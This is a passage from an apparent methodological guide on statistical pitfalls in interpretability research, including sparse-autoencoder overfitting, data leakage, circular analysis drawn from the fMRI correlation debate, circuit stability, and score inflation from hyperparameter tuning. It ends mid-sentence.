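We can get a rough idea of whether it matters to score a dictionary on its training activations by comparing the dictionary's size with the size of its training data. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) trained two kinds of dictionary on the same attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They trained the task dictionaries only on prompts for indirect object identification, and the full-corpus dictionaries on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The training details below come from the preprint of the same title (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), and the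 ratios in the third row are calculated from them.

| | Task dictionary | Full-corpus dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Training activations | 20,000, used many times | 250 million |
| Numbers in the training data per weight | About 10 | About 15,000 |
| Held-out activations | 8,000 | 81,920 |

Each activation has 64 numbers, so the task dictionary had to fit 1.28 million numbers with about 132,000 weights. The preprint describes resetting inactive latents every 500 passes through the data, which implies that training lasted longer.

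In ordinary linear regression with *p* weights and *n* data points, the squared error on new data exceeds the squared error on the training data by about 2*p*/*n* times the noise variance. If dictionaries behaved the same way, this gap would be about a fifth of the noise variance for the task dictionary and about 0.01% of it for the full-corpus dictionary. Because a dictionary is not a linear regression, and its sparsity penalty limits how closely it can fit, these figures indicate only that the gap is likely to be thousands of times smaller for the full-corpus dictionary.

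Training in a single pass also keeps the error in the training log close to a held-out score, because each batch of activations is new to the dictionary when the training program computes its error. Many large dictionaries are trained this way on hundreds of millions or billions of tokens, and for them, setting aside a test set hardly changes the measured average reconstruction error.

However, the average can hide problems with rare latents. A latent that fires once in a million tokens will fire about 500 times in a training run of 500 million tokens, but only about five times in a run of 5 million. A dictionary trained on the shorter run would have to learn the latent's direction from those five activations, and any noise they share would become part of the direction.

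### Task dictionaries against full-corpus dictionaries

The task dictionaries did much better on the task. In one test, Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations of a group of heads with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much higher the network still scored the right name than the wrong one. Most task dictionaries preserved over 80 per cent of this difference, on a scale where zero is the result of replacing the activations with their average. The full-corpus dictionaries preserved noticeably less.

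Another test involved adding and removing latents to try to change one property of the prompt, such as which of the two names came first. According to the preprint, a task dictionary could change the order of the names with six latents or fewer, whereas a full-corpus dictionary often needed 32 or more to have a clear effect on any property.

Makelov and colleagues suggest that this result arose because the training data suited the task better. Their design favours this explanation over overfitting, even though the task dictionaries saw a small dataset many times. They tested these dictionaries on held-out prompts written from a template that did not appear in training. A dictionary that had only memorised its 20,000 activations should have done badly on these prompts.

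If the dictionaries did well because they specialised in the task, their scores are valid evidence for claims about that task. The scores would be misleading as evidence that dictionaries trained on general text find the same latents, because those dictionaries have a different target distribution. We can't use the comparison to measure the size of any memorisation effect, because the two kinds of dictionary also differed in width, training text and number of passes.

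The held-out scores also have weaknesses. Makelov and colleagues in effect tuned on the test data, because they chose each task dictionary's sparsity penalty and training checkpoint by its test-set scores. The preprint is also unclear about how separate the training and test sets were. It says the 216 names were divided evenly between training and test prompts, but elsewhere it counts about 93,000 possible combinations of two names and their order, which requires all 216 names in one pool.

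This uncertainty matters because a dictionary can memorise combinations as well as individual prompts. Makelov and colleagues describe an extreme case, a dictionary with one latent for each combination, which would need about 100,000 latents, far more than they trained. It would represent every prompt almost perfectly with a single active latent, but nobody could use it to change one name without changing the other. If the test prompts contained the same combinations as the training prompts, this dictionary would pass a held-out test of reconstruction and sparsity, and only a test on held-out combinations would reveal the problem.

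As a control, they also trained dictionaries while keeping the directions used to rebuild activations frozen at their random starting values. These dictionaries were much worse than ordinary task dictionaries at editing the prompt's properties, so the task dictionaries' learned directions carried useful information. In the preprint, however, the control dictionaries were about as good as the full-corpus dictionaries, which suggests that the full-corpus dictionaries had learned little that was useful for this task.

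Fitting the training data harder does not always raise a dictionary's scores. In one attention head, the task dictionaries found latents for most names in the indirect-object role (Mary, in the earlier example) but few for names in the subject role (John). Makelov and colleagues therefore enlarged the training set to 100,000 prompts and tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents and training runs of up to 6,000 passes. No setting produced more than 22 latents for individual subject names. They traced the problem partly to slightly weaker subject directions. The result suggests that memorisation does not easily inflate this kind of recovery score.

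### Dictionaries trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens

A more direct way to study the effect of data size is to vary the size and keep the text the same. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues did this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using four types of dictionary and three language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million.

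Dictionaries needed surprisingly little data to reconstruct activations well. The reconstruction score measures how well the network still predicts the next token when its activations are replaced with reconstructions, on a scale where 1 means no loss in performance. One dictionary on Gemma 2 2B scored 0.993 after training on 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million. The version trained on less data was slightly less sparse, with about 1,400 active latents per token against 1,290. Explanation scores sometimes rose with more data and sometimes fell.

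The latents themselves changed much more. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a small dictionary with one in the reference, choosing the pairs to make their directions as similar as possible. They did this separately for the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, and the decoder, which determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. A latent has a loose match if both pairings give it the same partner, and a strict match if the cosine similarity is also above 0.7 in both, where 1 means identical directions. The table gives the results for two types of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B.

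| Training tokens | BatchTopK, loose match | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, loose match | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Two loosely matched latents may have little in common. In one pair, a language model described the small dictionary's latent as responding to medical words, especially those about cancer, and the latent matched to it as responding to mathematical expressions, code and formatting.

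Good held-out reconstruction is poor evidence that a second dictionary would contain the same latents, because two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well from different directions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the latents will come to agree as the amount of data grows if, among other conditions, only one set of directions is best for the training objective. Nobody knows whether real activations satisfy this condition.

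The low match rates do not show that the unmatched latents are artefacts of a small sample. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn substantially different latents. The main results do not compare two dictionaries of the same size with different starting weights, so they do not show how much disagreement is normal.

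The figures may also be biased in the other direction. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. This is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of latents, so the runs probably began from the same random weights. If so, some of the agreement may come from that shared starting point. The smaller dictionaries also seem to have been trained on a subset of the activations used to train the reference dictionary, so the figures are weak evidence of whether a latent would recur in a dictionary trained on different text.

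Training length is a further complication. Ghosh and colleagues say that they used each activation once and kept the number of training steps fixed, but these claims seem incompatible. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the small dictionaries had fewer training steps, unfinished training may explain some of the mismatch.

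The choice of training activations also affected the results. Ghosh and colleagues sometimes chose activations that were as far apart as possible instead of sampling at random. This raised explanation scores in 79 per cent of matched comparisons but made reconstruction worse, especially with little data. In the 5-million-token sample for Gemma 2 2B, the chosen activation vectors were on average 29 per cent longer than those in the full stream. A difference in training data can therefore change scores without any memorising, as probably happened with the task dictionaries.

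### The missing measurement

Neither of these dictionary studies reports scores on both the training activations and new ones, so neither measures the gap directly. For dictionaries trained in one pass, the counting argument and the small difference between 5 and 500 million tokens both suggest that the gap in reconstruction error is tiny. For task dictionaries, we have only the rough estimate from regression.

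A researcher could easily measure this by running the finished dictionary on some of its training text and on an equal amount of new text from the same source, then comparing the error and the number of active latents. Rare latents would be worth measuring separately, because an average over the whole dictionary would hide a gap in them.

### Pre-processing before the split

A researcher who holds out test prompts for a probe may still have used them in pre-processing. This happens most often in normalisation, when the researcher subtracts the average activation and rescales the result. If the average covers all 1,000 prompts, each test prompt contributes a thousandth of it. Sharma and Roth found that this kind of step barely changed scores on tabular data, and there is no obvious reason to expect activations to differ. The same holds for an average used to replace removed components in a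 circuit, unless it comes from only a handful of prompts.

Fitting a dictionary on all the prompts before splitting them is more serious, because the dictionary has many more weights. It may assign latents to peculiarities of the test prompts and so represent those prompts better than new ones. A probe that reads those latents could then score higher on the test prompts than on new ones. The effect should be negligible if the prompts make up a few thousand of the billions of tokens the dictionary is trained on, but it could be substantial if they are the dictionary's whole training set.

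A random-label check will not detect this leak. The dictionary is fitted without labels, so if the labels are random, the probe will still get 50 per cent on the test prompts. The leak can only make a real signal look easier to read than it is. A researcher can detect the leak by fitting a second dictionary without the test prompts and comparing the probe's accuracy with each dictionary.

Pre-processing that uses the labels is more dangerous, as it was in the civil-war studies. Makelov and colleagues built supervised dictionaries to compare with their ordinary ones. Each direction in a supervised dictionary is the average activation of all prompts with a given property, such as "Mary" as the indirect object, minus the overall average. With 20,000 prompts and 216 names, each name's average covers about 93 prompts. If the dictionaries were scored on those same prompts, each prompt would contribute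 about 1 per cent of the average used to reconstruct it, as in Sharma's target encoding, and its reconstruction would look slightly too good. Makelov and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the supervised dictionaries on a separate sample of 5,000 prompts.

The safe procedure is to split the prompts into training and test sets first, compute every average and fit every dictionary on the training set, and then apply them unchanged to the test set. For their full-corpus dictionaries, Makelov and colleagues computed the average activation and the typical activation length on 10 million activations before training, then kept both fixed.

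### Repeated text

Web text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, cookie notices and news stories copied between sites. Even if a researcher holds out whole documents, the same licence may appear in both the training and test documents. A language model computes identical activations for a passage whenever it comes at the start of the input, because each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point. If different text comes before the passage, the activations will usually be similar but not identical.

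Repeats of training text in the test set probably have little effect on a dictionary's average error. If 5 per cent of test tokens are repeats and the dictionary's error on them is half its error on new text, the reported error will be 2.5 per cent lower than the error on new text. The repeats are a problem only if the claim is about text the dictionary has not seen. If the claim is about web text in general, they belong in the test, because future web pages will also contain repeated text such as cookie notices.

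Repeated text can distort explanation scores more. Researchers usually show the explaining model the excerpts on which a latent fires most strongly. If several of these are copies of one licence, a random split may give some copies to the explaining model and others to the scorer. The explanation "the text of this licence" will then score well, even if the latent also fires on contracts and terms of service. Removing copies before choosing the excerpts prevents this.

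Examples can also appear on both sides because of a programming error, even if the corpus has no repeats. Chen reports such an error in delphi, a public program for generating and scoring explanations. Delphi resets its random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices, to the same value before drawing examples for the explaining model and again before drawing those for the test. As a result, 10 of each latent's 50 test examples were also among those that the explaining model had read, which has the same effect as duplicates (L1.4).

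Chen did not plan this check in advance and does not estimate how much the overlap affects scores. The effect is limited because only 10 of the 50 examples are shared. If an explanation leads to the right answer for 80 per cent of the unseen examples and all 10 shared ones, it scores 84 per cent rather than 80. The true effect is probably smaller, since a short description seldom captures every example it was based on, and any other items in the test would dilute it further. The overlap could still affect a comparison between two explaining models, because a model that quotes its examples would gain more from it than one that generalises from them. Using a different seed for the test examples would reduce the overlap to chance, and excluding the examples shown to the explaining model would remove it.

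## What happens when a method chooses the prompts, latents or examples it is judged on?

A score can be too high even when every probe and dictionary was fit on separate data, if the researcher used that score to choose what to report. This is why the best of the 1,000 coin-flipping latents described earlier seemed to detect truth. Similarly, dropping the prompts on which a circuit does badly makes the circuit look more faithful than it is. Neuroscientists debated the same mistake in 2009 and produced some useful numbers.

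### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Functional MRI divides an image of the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically 40,000 to 500,000, and records a signal in each that depends on blood oxygen. In the 2000s, researchers often scanned a group of people, measured a trait such as anxiety with a questionnaire, and looked for voxels whose activity correlated with the trait across people.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, thought many of the published correlations were implausibly high. Noise in either measurement weakens the correlation between them:

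observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scan × reliability of the questionnaire)

Reliability is how well a measurement agrees with a repeat of itself. Vul and colleagues estimated it at about 0.7 for voxels and 0.8 for questionnaires, so even a perfect relationship should give an observed correlation of only about 0.74. Yet one team, studying 13 people, had reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain region, and another had reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety.

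Vul and colleagues asked how the voxels had been chosen in 55 articles and received answers for 53. In 28 of the studies, the researchers had correlated activity in every voxel with the trait, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same scans. *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) reports that 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 in the sample came from analyses of this kind.

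Pure noise can produce such results. Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments using only random numbers, each with 10 people, 10,000 voxels and a questionnaire score. They kept the voxels that correlated positively with the score at p < 0.01. With only 10 people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass, so every voxel they kept had a strong correlation. Averaging these voxels raised the correlation further, because the noise they did not share cancelled out. Vul and colleagues also compared 3,315 stocks with the temperature on an Alaskan island over ten trading days, and the set of stocks they picked had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

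*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) gave the same warning about neuroscience in general and popularised the term "double dipping" for selecting and measuring with the same data. Double dipping is harmless if the reported statistic is independent of the selection rule, as the paper acknowledges, but independence is easy to misjudge. A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, gives a region the same true response to conditions A and B and none to C and D. If a researcher defines the region by the difference between A and D, then compares A with B on the same data, the difference between A and B is significant at p < 0.01. This happens because the selection favours voxels in which noise raised the response to A, and the same noise inflates A in the comparison with B. The false difference disappears when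 the researcher defines the region with independent data.

An interpretability researcher could repeat this mistake by choosing latents that fire more on true statements than on unrelated text, then testing on the same prompts whether those latents fire more on true statements than on false ones.

Selection can also create a false contrast between two groups. Vul and colleagues describe a study of jealousy in which one brain region's activity correlated with self-reported jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked the region because it correlated with jealousy in men, so only the men's figure was circular. Similarly, a latent chosen for its score on English prompts will tend to look specific to English when someone tests it on French ones.

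Selection can bias a result even when nobody picks the best performer. *Ten common statistical mistakes*, a guide for authors and reviewers, gives the example of a treatment that has no overall effect on a group of neurons. Researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were quiet by chance and are unlikely to be as quiet when measured again. For the same reason, latents that look inactive on one small set of prompts before fine-tuning will tend to look more active on a second set afterwards.

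### The replies to Vul

In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager defended the studies. They argued that searching the whole brain is a valid single test of where a correlation exists, and that the published correlations only describe the result of that test. They also used Vul's survey to estimate the bias at about 0.12, which they considered modest.

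Vul and colleagues agreed that a search can locate a real correlation if the researcher corrects properly for the number of voxels. They objected to the size of the reported correlations, and showed that researchers had relied on those sizes. One paper claimed that activity in a brain region explained 74 per cent of the variation in people's awareness of their own bodily signals, against 16 per cent for a personality questionnaire. Vul and colleagues also rejected the estimate of 0.12, because the bias depends on each study's sample, threshold and noise. They knew of only one reanalysis with independent data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, reducing the variance explained from 66 to 31 per cent.

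Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples. With 20 people and a significance threshold of p < 0.005, a correlation must exceed 0.6 to be significant. When the true correlation was 0.4, the significant correlations in Yarkoni's simulation averaged 0.69. The inflation occurs even if the researcher fixes the brain regions in advance, because leaving out non-significant results is itself a form of selection. Vul and colleagues accepted that small samples make the problem worse.

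Yarkoni's point applies to held-out prompts. If a researcher tests ten latents on new prompts and reports only the three that did well, the scores of those three are too high again. New data remove the bias only if the researcher reports every result.

### The best of 16,384 noise latents

Picking latents from a dictionary poses the same statistical problem as picking voxels from a brain scan, with prompts in place of people. Suppose a researcher has 100 prompts, half of them true statements and half false, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents whose activations are pure noise. The correlation between any one latent and the label is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The strongest of the 16,384 correlations will usually be about four standard deviations from zero, so the best latent will have a correlation of about 0.4 or −0.4. On 100 new prompts, the same latent's correlation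 will be zero on average, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

The usual significance test gives a correlation of 0.4 on 100 prompts a p-value of about 0.00004, but this assumes that the researcher tested only one latent. A researcher who tests 16,384 latents should expect about 0.6 of them to correlate that strongly by chance. Multiplying the p-value by the number of latents, known as the Bonferroni correction, would show that the result is unremarkable. If the latent did have some real connection to truth, its true correlation would still usually be lower than the one the search found, because picking the highest correlation favors latents whose correlations were raised by chance. The Bonferroni correction doesn't adjust for this.

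The table gives the expected strength of the best noise latent for other search sizes, calculated from the normal approximation with a small-sample correction.

| Labelled prompts | Best of 1,000 latents | Best of 16,384 | Best of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The number of prompts affects the best correlation far more than the number of latents does. On 100 prompts, making the dictionary 65 times larger raises the best correlation by less than 0.1, but using 1,000 prompts instead of 100 cuts it by about two thirds.

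Real latents are inactive on most inputs, which makes the result of a search look even more convincing. Suppose each noise latent fires on exactly 10 of the 100 prompts, chosen at random. The chance that all 10 are true statements is about 1 in 1,700, so about ten of the 16,384 latents will fire only on true statements. A researcher who finds one of them will see no activations on false statements, but on new prompts half of its activations will be on false statements.

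Vul and colleagues recommended that brain researchers choose voxels using half of each person's scans and measure the correlation using the other half, although they later accepted that it may be necessary to use different people. Interpretability researchers can't do the same with repeated runs of a prompt, because each run gives the same activations. The chance variation comes from which prompts the researcher collected, so the only remedy is to measure the chosen latent on other prompts.

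### Keeping only some of the prompts

Researchers often discard prompts the network answers wrongly before looking for a mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, apply a similar rule to whole tasks by studying each network only on tasks it does reasonably well. They argue that a circuit is meaningful only for something the network does reliably. This is sensible, since a network that guesses at sums has no addition mechanism to find.

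Testing a method only on prompts the network answers correctly is a fair way to limit a claim, because the filter doesn't depend on how well the method did. Anyone can apply it to a new prompt by checking the network's answer. The claim is then only about how the network gets answers right, and the score on the filtered prompts is the right score for that claim.

A circuit's score can mislead when it is reported without saying that it covers only prompts the network answers correctly. Suppose the network answers 70 of 100 prompts correctly, and a circuit gives the network's answer on 63 of those 70 but on only 9 of the other 30. The circuit matches the network on 90 per cent of the filtered prompts and 72 per cent of all of them. Someone who wants to know why the network makes mistakes needs the result on the 30 prompts that the filter removed.

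Filtering can also distort a comparison between networks. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from networks that predict the next step of a formal proof. They focused on networks trained with reinforcement learning because these were more accurate, which left more prompts that both networks in a comparison could solve. That gives a larger sample, but the networks' circuits may be most alike on the prompts that both solve. Overlap on those prompts is little evidence of how similar the circuits are on prompts that only one network solves.

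Researchers can test circuits without filtering out the examples the network gets wrong. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) disabled circuits and measured the fall in accuracy as a share of the network's normal accuracy. Readers can also see how often the network was right before the circuits were disabled.

Keeping only the prompts on which the method itself gives a clean result is much harder to justify. Suppose a circuit's faithfulness varies between prompts with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Keeping only prompts above 0.7 would leave about one in six, with an average faithfulness of about 0.8. Each measurement is accurate, and rerunning the prompts would give the same numbers, but the sample is unrepresentative. This is sampling bias (L3.3), as in the autism study that left out the borderline cases.

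A researcher may still exclude some prompts, provided the choice doesn't depend on how well the method did on them. For example, they could accept a circuit only if the dictionary behind it reconstructs the activations with less than a certain error. They should then report both the share of prompts accepted and the score on those prompts. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported the first of these in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), where they traced the steps behind a language model's answers. They said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. "Satisfying" is a matter of judgement, but without that sentence, a reader of their case studies could easily suppose that the method usually works.

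### Scoring a circuit on the prompts that produced it

Researchers often build a circuit from the connections, or edges, with the largest average effect over the discovery prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuit depends on those prompts. They found circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using gradients to estimate each edge's effect.

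One experiment used 100 new datasets made by bootstrap resampling, drawing prompts at random from the original set with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Other experiments used paraphrased prompts or new datasets from the same source. In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's. Both are averages over the models and tasks.

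| Change to the prompts | Overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

We shouldn't read much into the order of the rows. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, and in one Llama model the circuits for that task disagreed with the network on about three quarters of prompts, so leaving the task out probably lowers the average error in the paraphrasing experiment. Resampling the old prompts also changed the circuits more than replacing them did, which is odd because bootstrap samples should vary about as much as fresh samples of the same size. The two experiments may have differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts.

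The instability arises partly because each edge's effect varies between prompts. In GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge on each prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With the fast gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean, which is too small to affect whether the strongest edges are included but enough to move many weaker ones across the cut-off. Some of the circuits were also so small that a single edge could change the overlap a great deal. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

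But two circuits can share few edges and still do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the network sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and should continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition with a natural mix of tokens. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

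Circuits from different bands had different edges, and so did repeated extractions from the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the other bands and found no reliable advantage for the band it came from. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. A researcher who looked only at the edges might have concluded that the network copies rare and common words in different ways. The cross-band test could have missed an advantage of less than about one to three percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. It detected a difference in small networks trained to use two separate mechanisms, so the null result is fairly convincing for this task.

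They also found a scoring error unrelated to the choice of prompts. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each chosen component, including connections that the method did not select. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, but the higher score is for a larger circuit than the one in the paper.

Rai and colleagues tested larger prompt changes than switching between rare and common tokens. For four tasks, they wrote 32 variants that kept the task the same but changed the grammar, complexity or subject matter, such as by naming three people instead of two. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 separate prompts for scoring it. For pairs of variants, they scored each variant's circuit on the other's test prompts. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower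 than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Task | Pairs tested | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the network receives a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must output what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on new questions of that type, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

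Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Even a small failure to transfer counts if it exceeds the noise. Still, only 3 of the 21 pairs for indirect object identification transferred in both directions. Sequence completion, which is close to the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, transferred every time, so the two papers agree where their tasks overlap.

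The circuit scored 0.93 on prompts that were not used to find it, so it reproduced most of the network's behaviour on them. This suggests that scoring a circuit on its own discovery prompts may do little harm if there are hundreds of them and the claim covers only that template. Neither Rai and colleagues nor Li and Subramani directly measured the difference between scores on discovery prompts and scores on separate prompts, because both used separate prompts for scoring, as they should. The difference could be much larger with ten or twenty discovery prompts instead of 600. In the evidence so far, a change in the kind of prompt is the bigger danger.

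A broader set of discovery prompts does not entirely solve the problem. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B from an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the circuits found on each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had evidently combined two mechanisms, which its score did not show. Held-out prompts from the same mix would have confirmed the score, but researchers could still have mistaken the two mechanisms for one.

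### Describing a latent from its strongest activations

The passages that activate a latent most strongly are often easy to summarise. The summary will do well if a researcher tests it on other passages that activate the latent very strongly, but these passages may show only a small and unusual part of what the latent does.

Suppose a latent seems to detect legal language and is described that way. Legal text accounts for 95 per cent of its strongest 1 per cent of activations, but only 40 per cent of the rest. The description scores 95 per cent when tested on the strongest activations and about 41 per cent when tested on a random sample of all activations. Removing duplicates would not help, because the gap arises even if no passage is used both to write the description and to test it. This is sampling bias again, since the first test covers only the strongest activations and the description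 covers all of them.

The choice of text matters as much as the choice of activations. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the BERT neurons mentioned earlier, which seemed interpretable only on a single dataset, in 2021. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly would suggest a simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to each collection covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

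The strongest activations are the right sample for some claims. If a monitoring tool raises an alarm only when a latent exceeds 80 per cent of its maximum, its users need to know only what the latent responds to above that level. The researcher should state the threshold and how often the latent exceeds it. Testing a general description, such as "this latent represents legal language", requires passages from the whole range of activation, preferably from more than one source of text. It also requires legal passages on which the latent doesn't activate, because a sample made up only of activations can't show which legal text fails to activate it.

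Averages can mislead in a similar way, even when the researcher has used every prompt. Suppose adding a direction to a network's activations is meant to make its answers more polite. On 60 per cent of prompts, the politeness score rises by 30 points, and on the other 40 per cent it falls by 20, so the average is a rise of 10 points. If the researcher reports this accurate average but illustrates it with a few prompts on which the score rose, readers will assume that the direction has a weak positive effect everywhere, when it makes answers less polite on two prompts in five. Reporting the share of prompts on which the score rose would prevent this.

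### Can a circuit be meant for a narrow task?

A researcher whose circuit fails on new kinds of prompt may reply, often reasonably, that it was never meant to cover them. The low score on questions about the eighth item is evidence against calling a circuit "the entity-binding circuit", but not against a claim limited to questions about the first item.

A researcher who replies by narrowing the claim has to give a boundary that someone else could apply. "Questions about the first item" qualifies because anyone can tell whether a new prompt falls inside it before running the circuit, which isn't possible with "prompts like the ones in our dataset". If the researcher tries seven variants and then defines the task as the two that worked, they have filtered the prompts by the method's score, and the narrower claim needs a test on new prompts within that boundary.

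A claim can also be wrong because it is too narrow. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from rare tokens. A paper could have called each one "the circuit for copying rare words" and correctly reported a good held-out score on rare words. That name would be misleading, because the circuit copies common words too. Only a test on common words could have shown this.

Li and Subramani ran a test of this kind on six tasks and five models. They found each circuit with 1,000 prompts, disabled it, and measured the damage on 200 separate prompts. They then did the same with the circuits of the other five tasks disabled. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers between the attention layers), disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding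 circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits shared many MLP blocks.

Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, in that disabling a task's own circuit did far more damage than disabling another task's. But the neurons in these circuits varied from prompt to prompt. Those that appeared in at least half of a task's single-prompt circuits typically made up only about 4 per cent of any one of those circuits, compared with 78 to 89 per cent for heads and blocks. The claim that a circuit of heads and blocks is specific to one task therefore failed for most of the circuits in this study, and a researcher who uses neurons instead will have trouble saying which ones the task's circuit contains.

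## How much do scores rise when hyperparameters are tuned on the testbed?

Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses before running a method. If a researcher tries many settings on a testbed and reports the best score, that score will usually be too high, because it is partly due to luck. The size of the rise depends mostly on how many settings they tried and how noisy the score is. It can be less than 0.005 on the least noisy dictionary metrics and about 0.07 on a test of a few hundred prompts.

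Every interpretability method has settings to tune, such as a probe's layer, a dictionary's width (its number of latents) and sparsity penalty, the threshold for including a component in a circuit, or the explaining model's prompt. Steering changes a network's output by adding a direction to its activations, and the researcher has to choose how strongly to add it. A researcher who tries every combination of five layers, five widths and two penalties has 50 combinations to compare.

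### The best of 50 settings

Suppose 50 settings are equally good, with a true score of 0.70, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. That is roughly the error in an accuracy measured on 230 prompts. The largest of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.25, so the expected best score is

0.70 + 2.25 × 0.03 ≈ 0.77

The researcher reports 0.77, but the winning setting will score 0.70 on new prompts, the same as the other 49. The table lists the expected best score for other numbers of settings. A standard error of 0.01 corresponds to about 2,100 prompts.

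| Settings tried | Error of 0.01 | Error of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.712 | 0.735 |
| 10 | 0.715 | 0.746 |
| 50 | 0.722 | 0.767 |
| 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.797 |

Trying five hyperparameter settings on the testbed produces half as much upward bias in the score as trying 50, so a researcher who tries only a few settings has not avoided the bias.

In practice the errors are rarely independent, because the researcher tests every setting on the same prompts, and an unusually hard set of prompts lowers all the scores together. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the gain from luck halves and the expected best score is 0.73.

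Settings also differ in quality, so tuning does some good. Suppose the true scores vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the same as that of the noise. The best measured score will then average about 0.795, and the true score of that setting about 0.75. The researcher will report a gain of nearly ten points when the real gain is about five.

Unequal tuning distorts comparisons the most. If a researcher tries 50 settings of a new method but runs the old one once with its default settings, the tuning alone can give the new method a lead of up to seven points.

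### How noisy are real scores?

The error of 0.03 was an assumption. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for dictionaries, to measure the noise in practice. Chanin scored one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B five times on each test, changing only the random seed.

Sparse probing measures how well a probe detects a concept from only *k* latents. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5. RAVEL's "cause" score measures whether editing latents changes a chosen attribute of an entity such as a city. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), the researcher trains a deliberately biased probe, removes *N* latents and measures how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the researcher removes *N* latents linked to one class and measures whether this damages that class's probe more than the other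 classes' probes.

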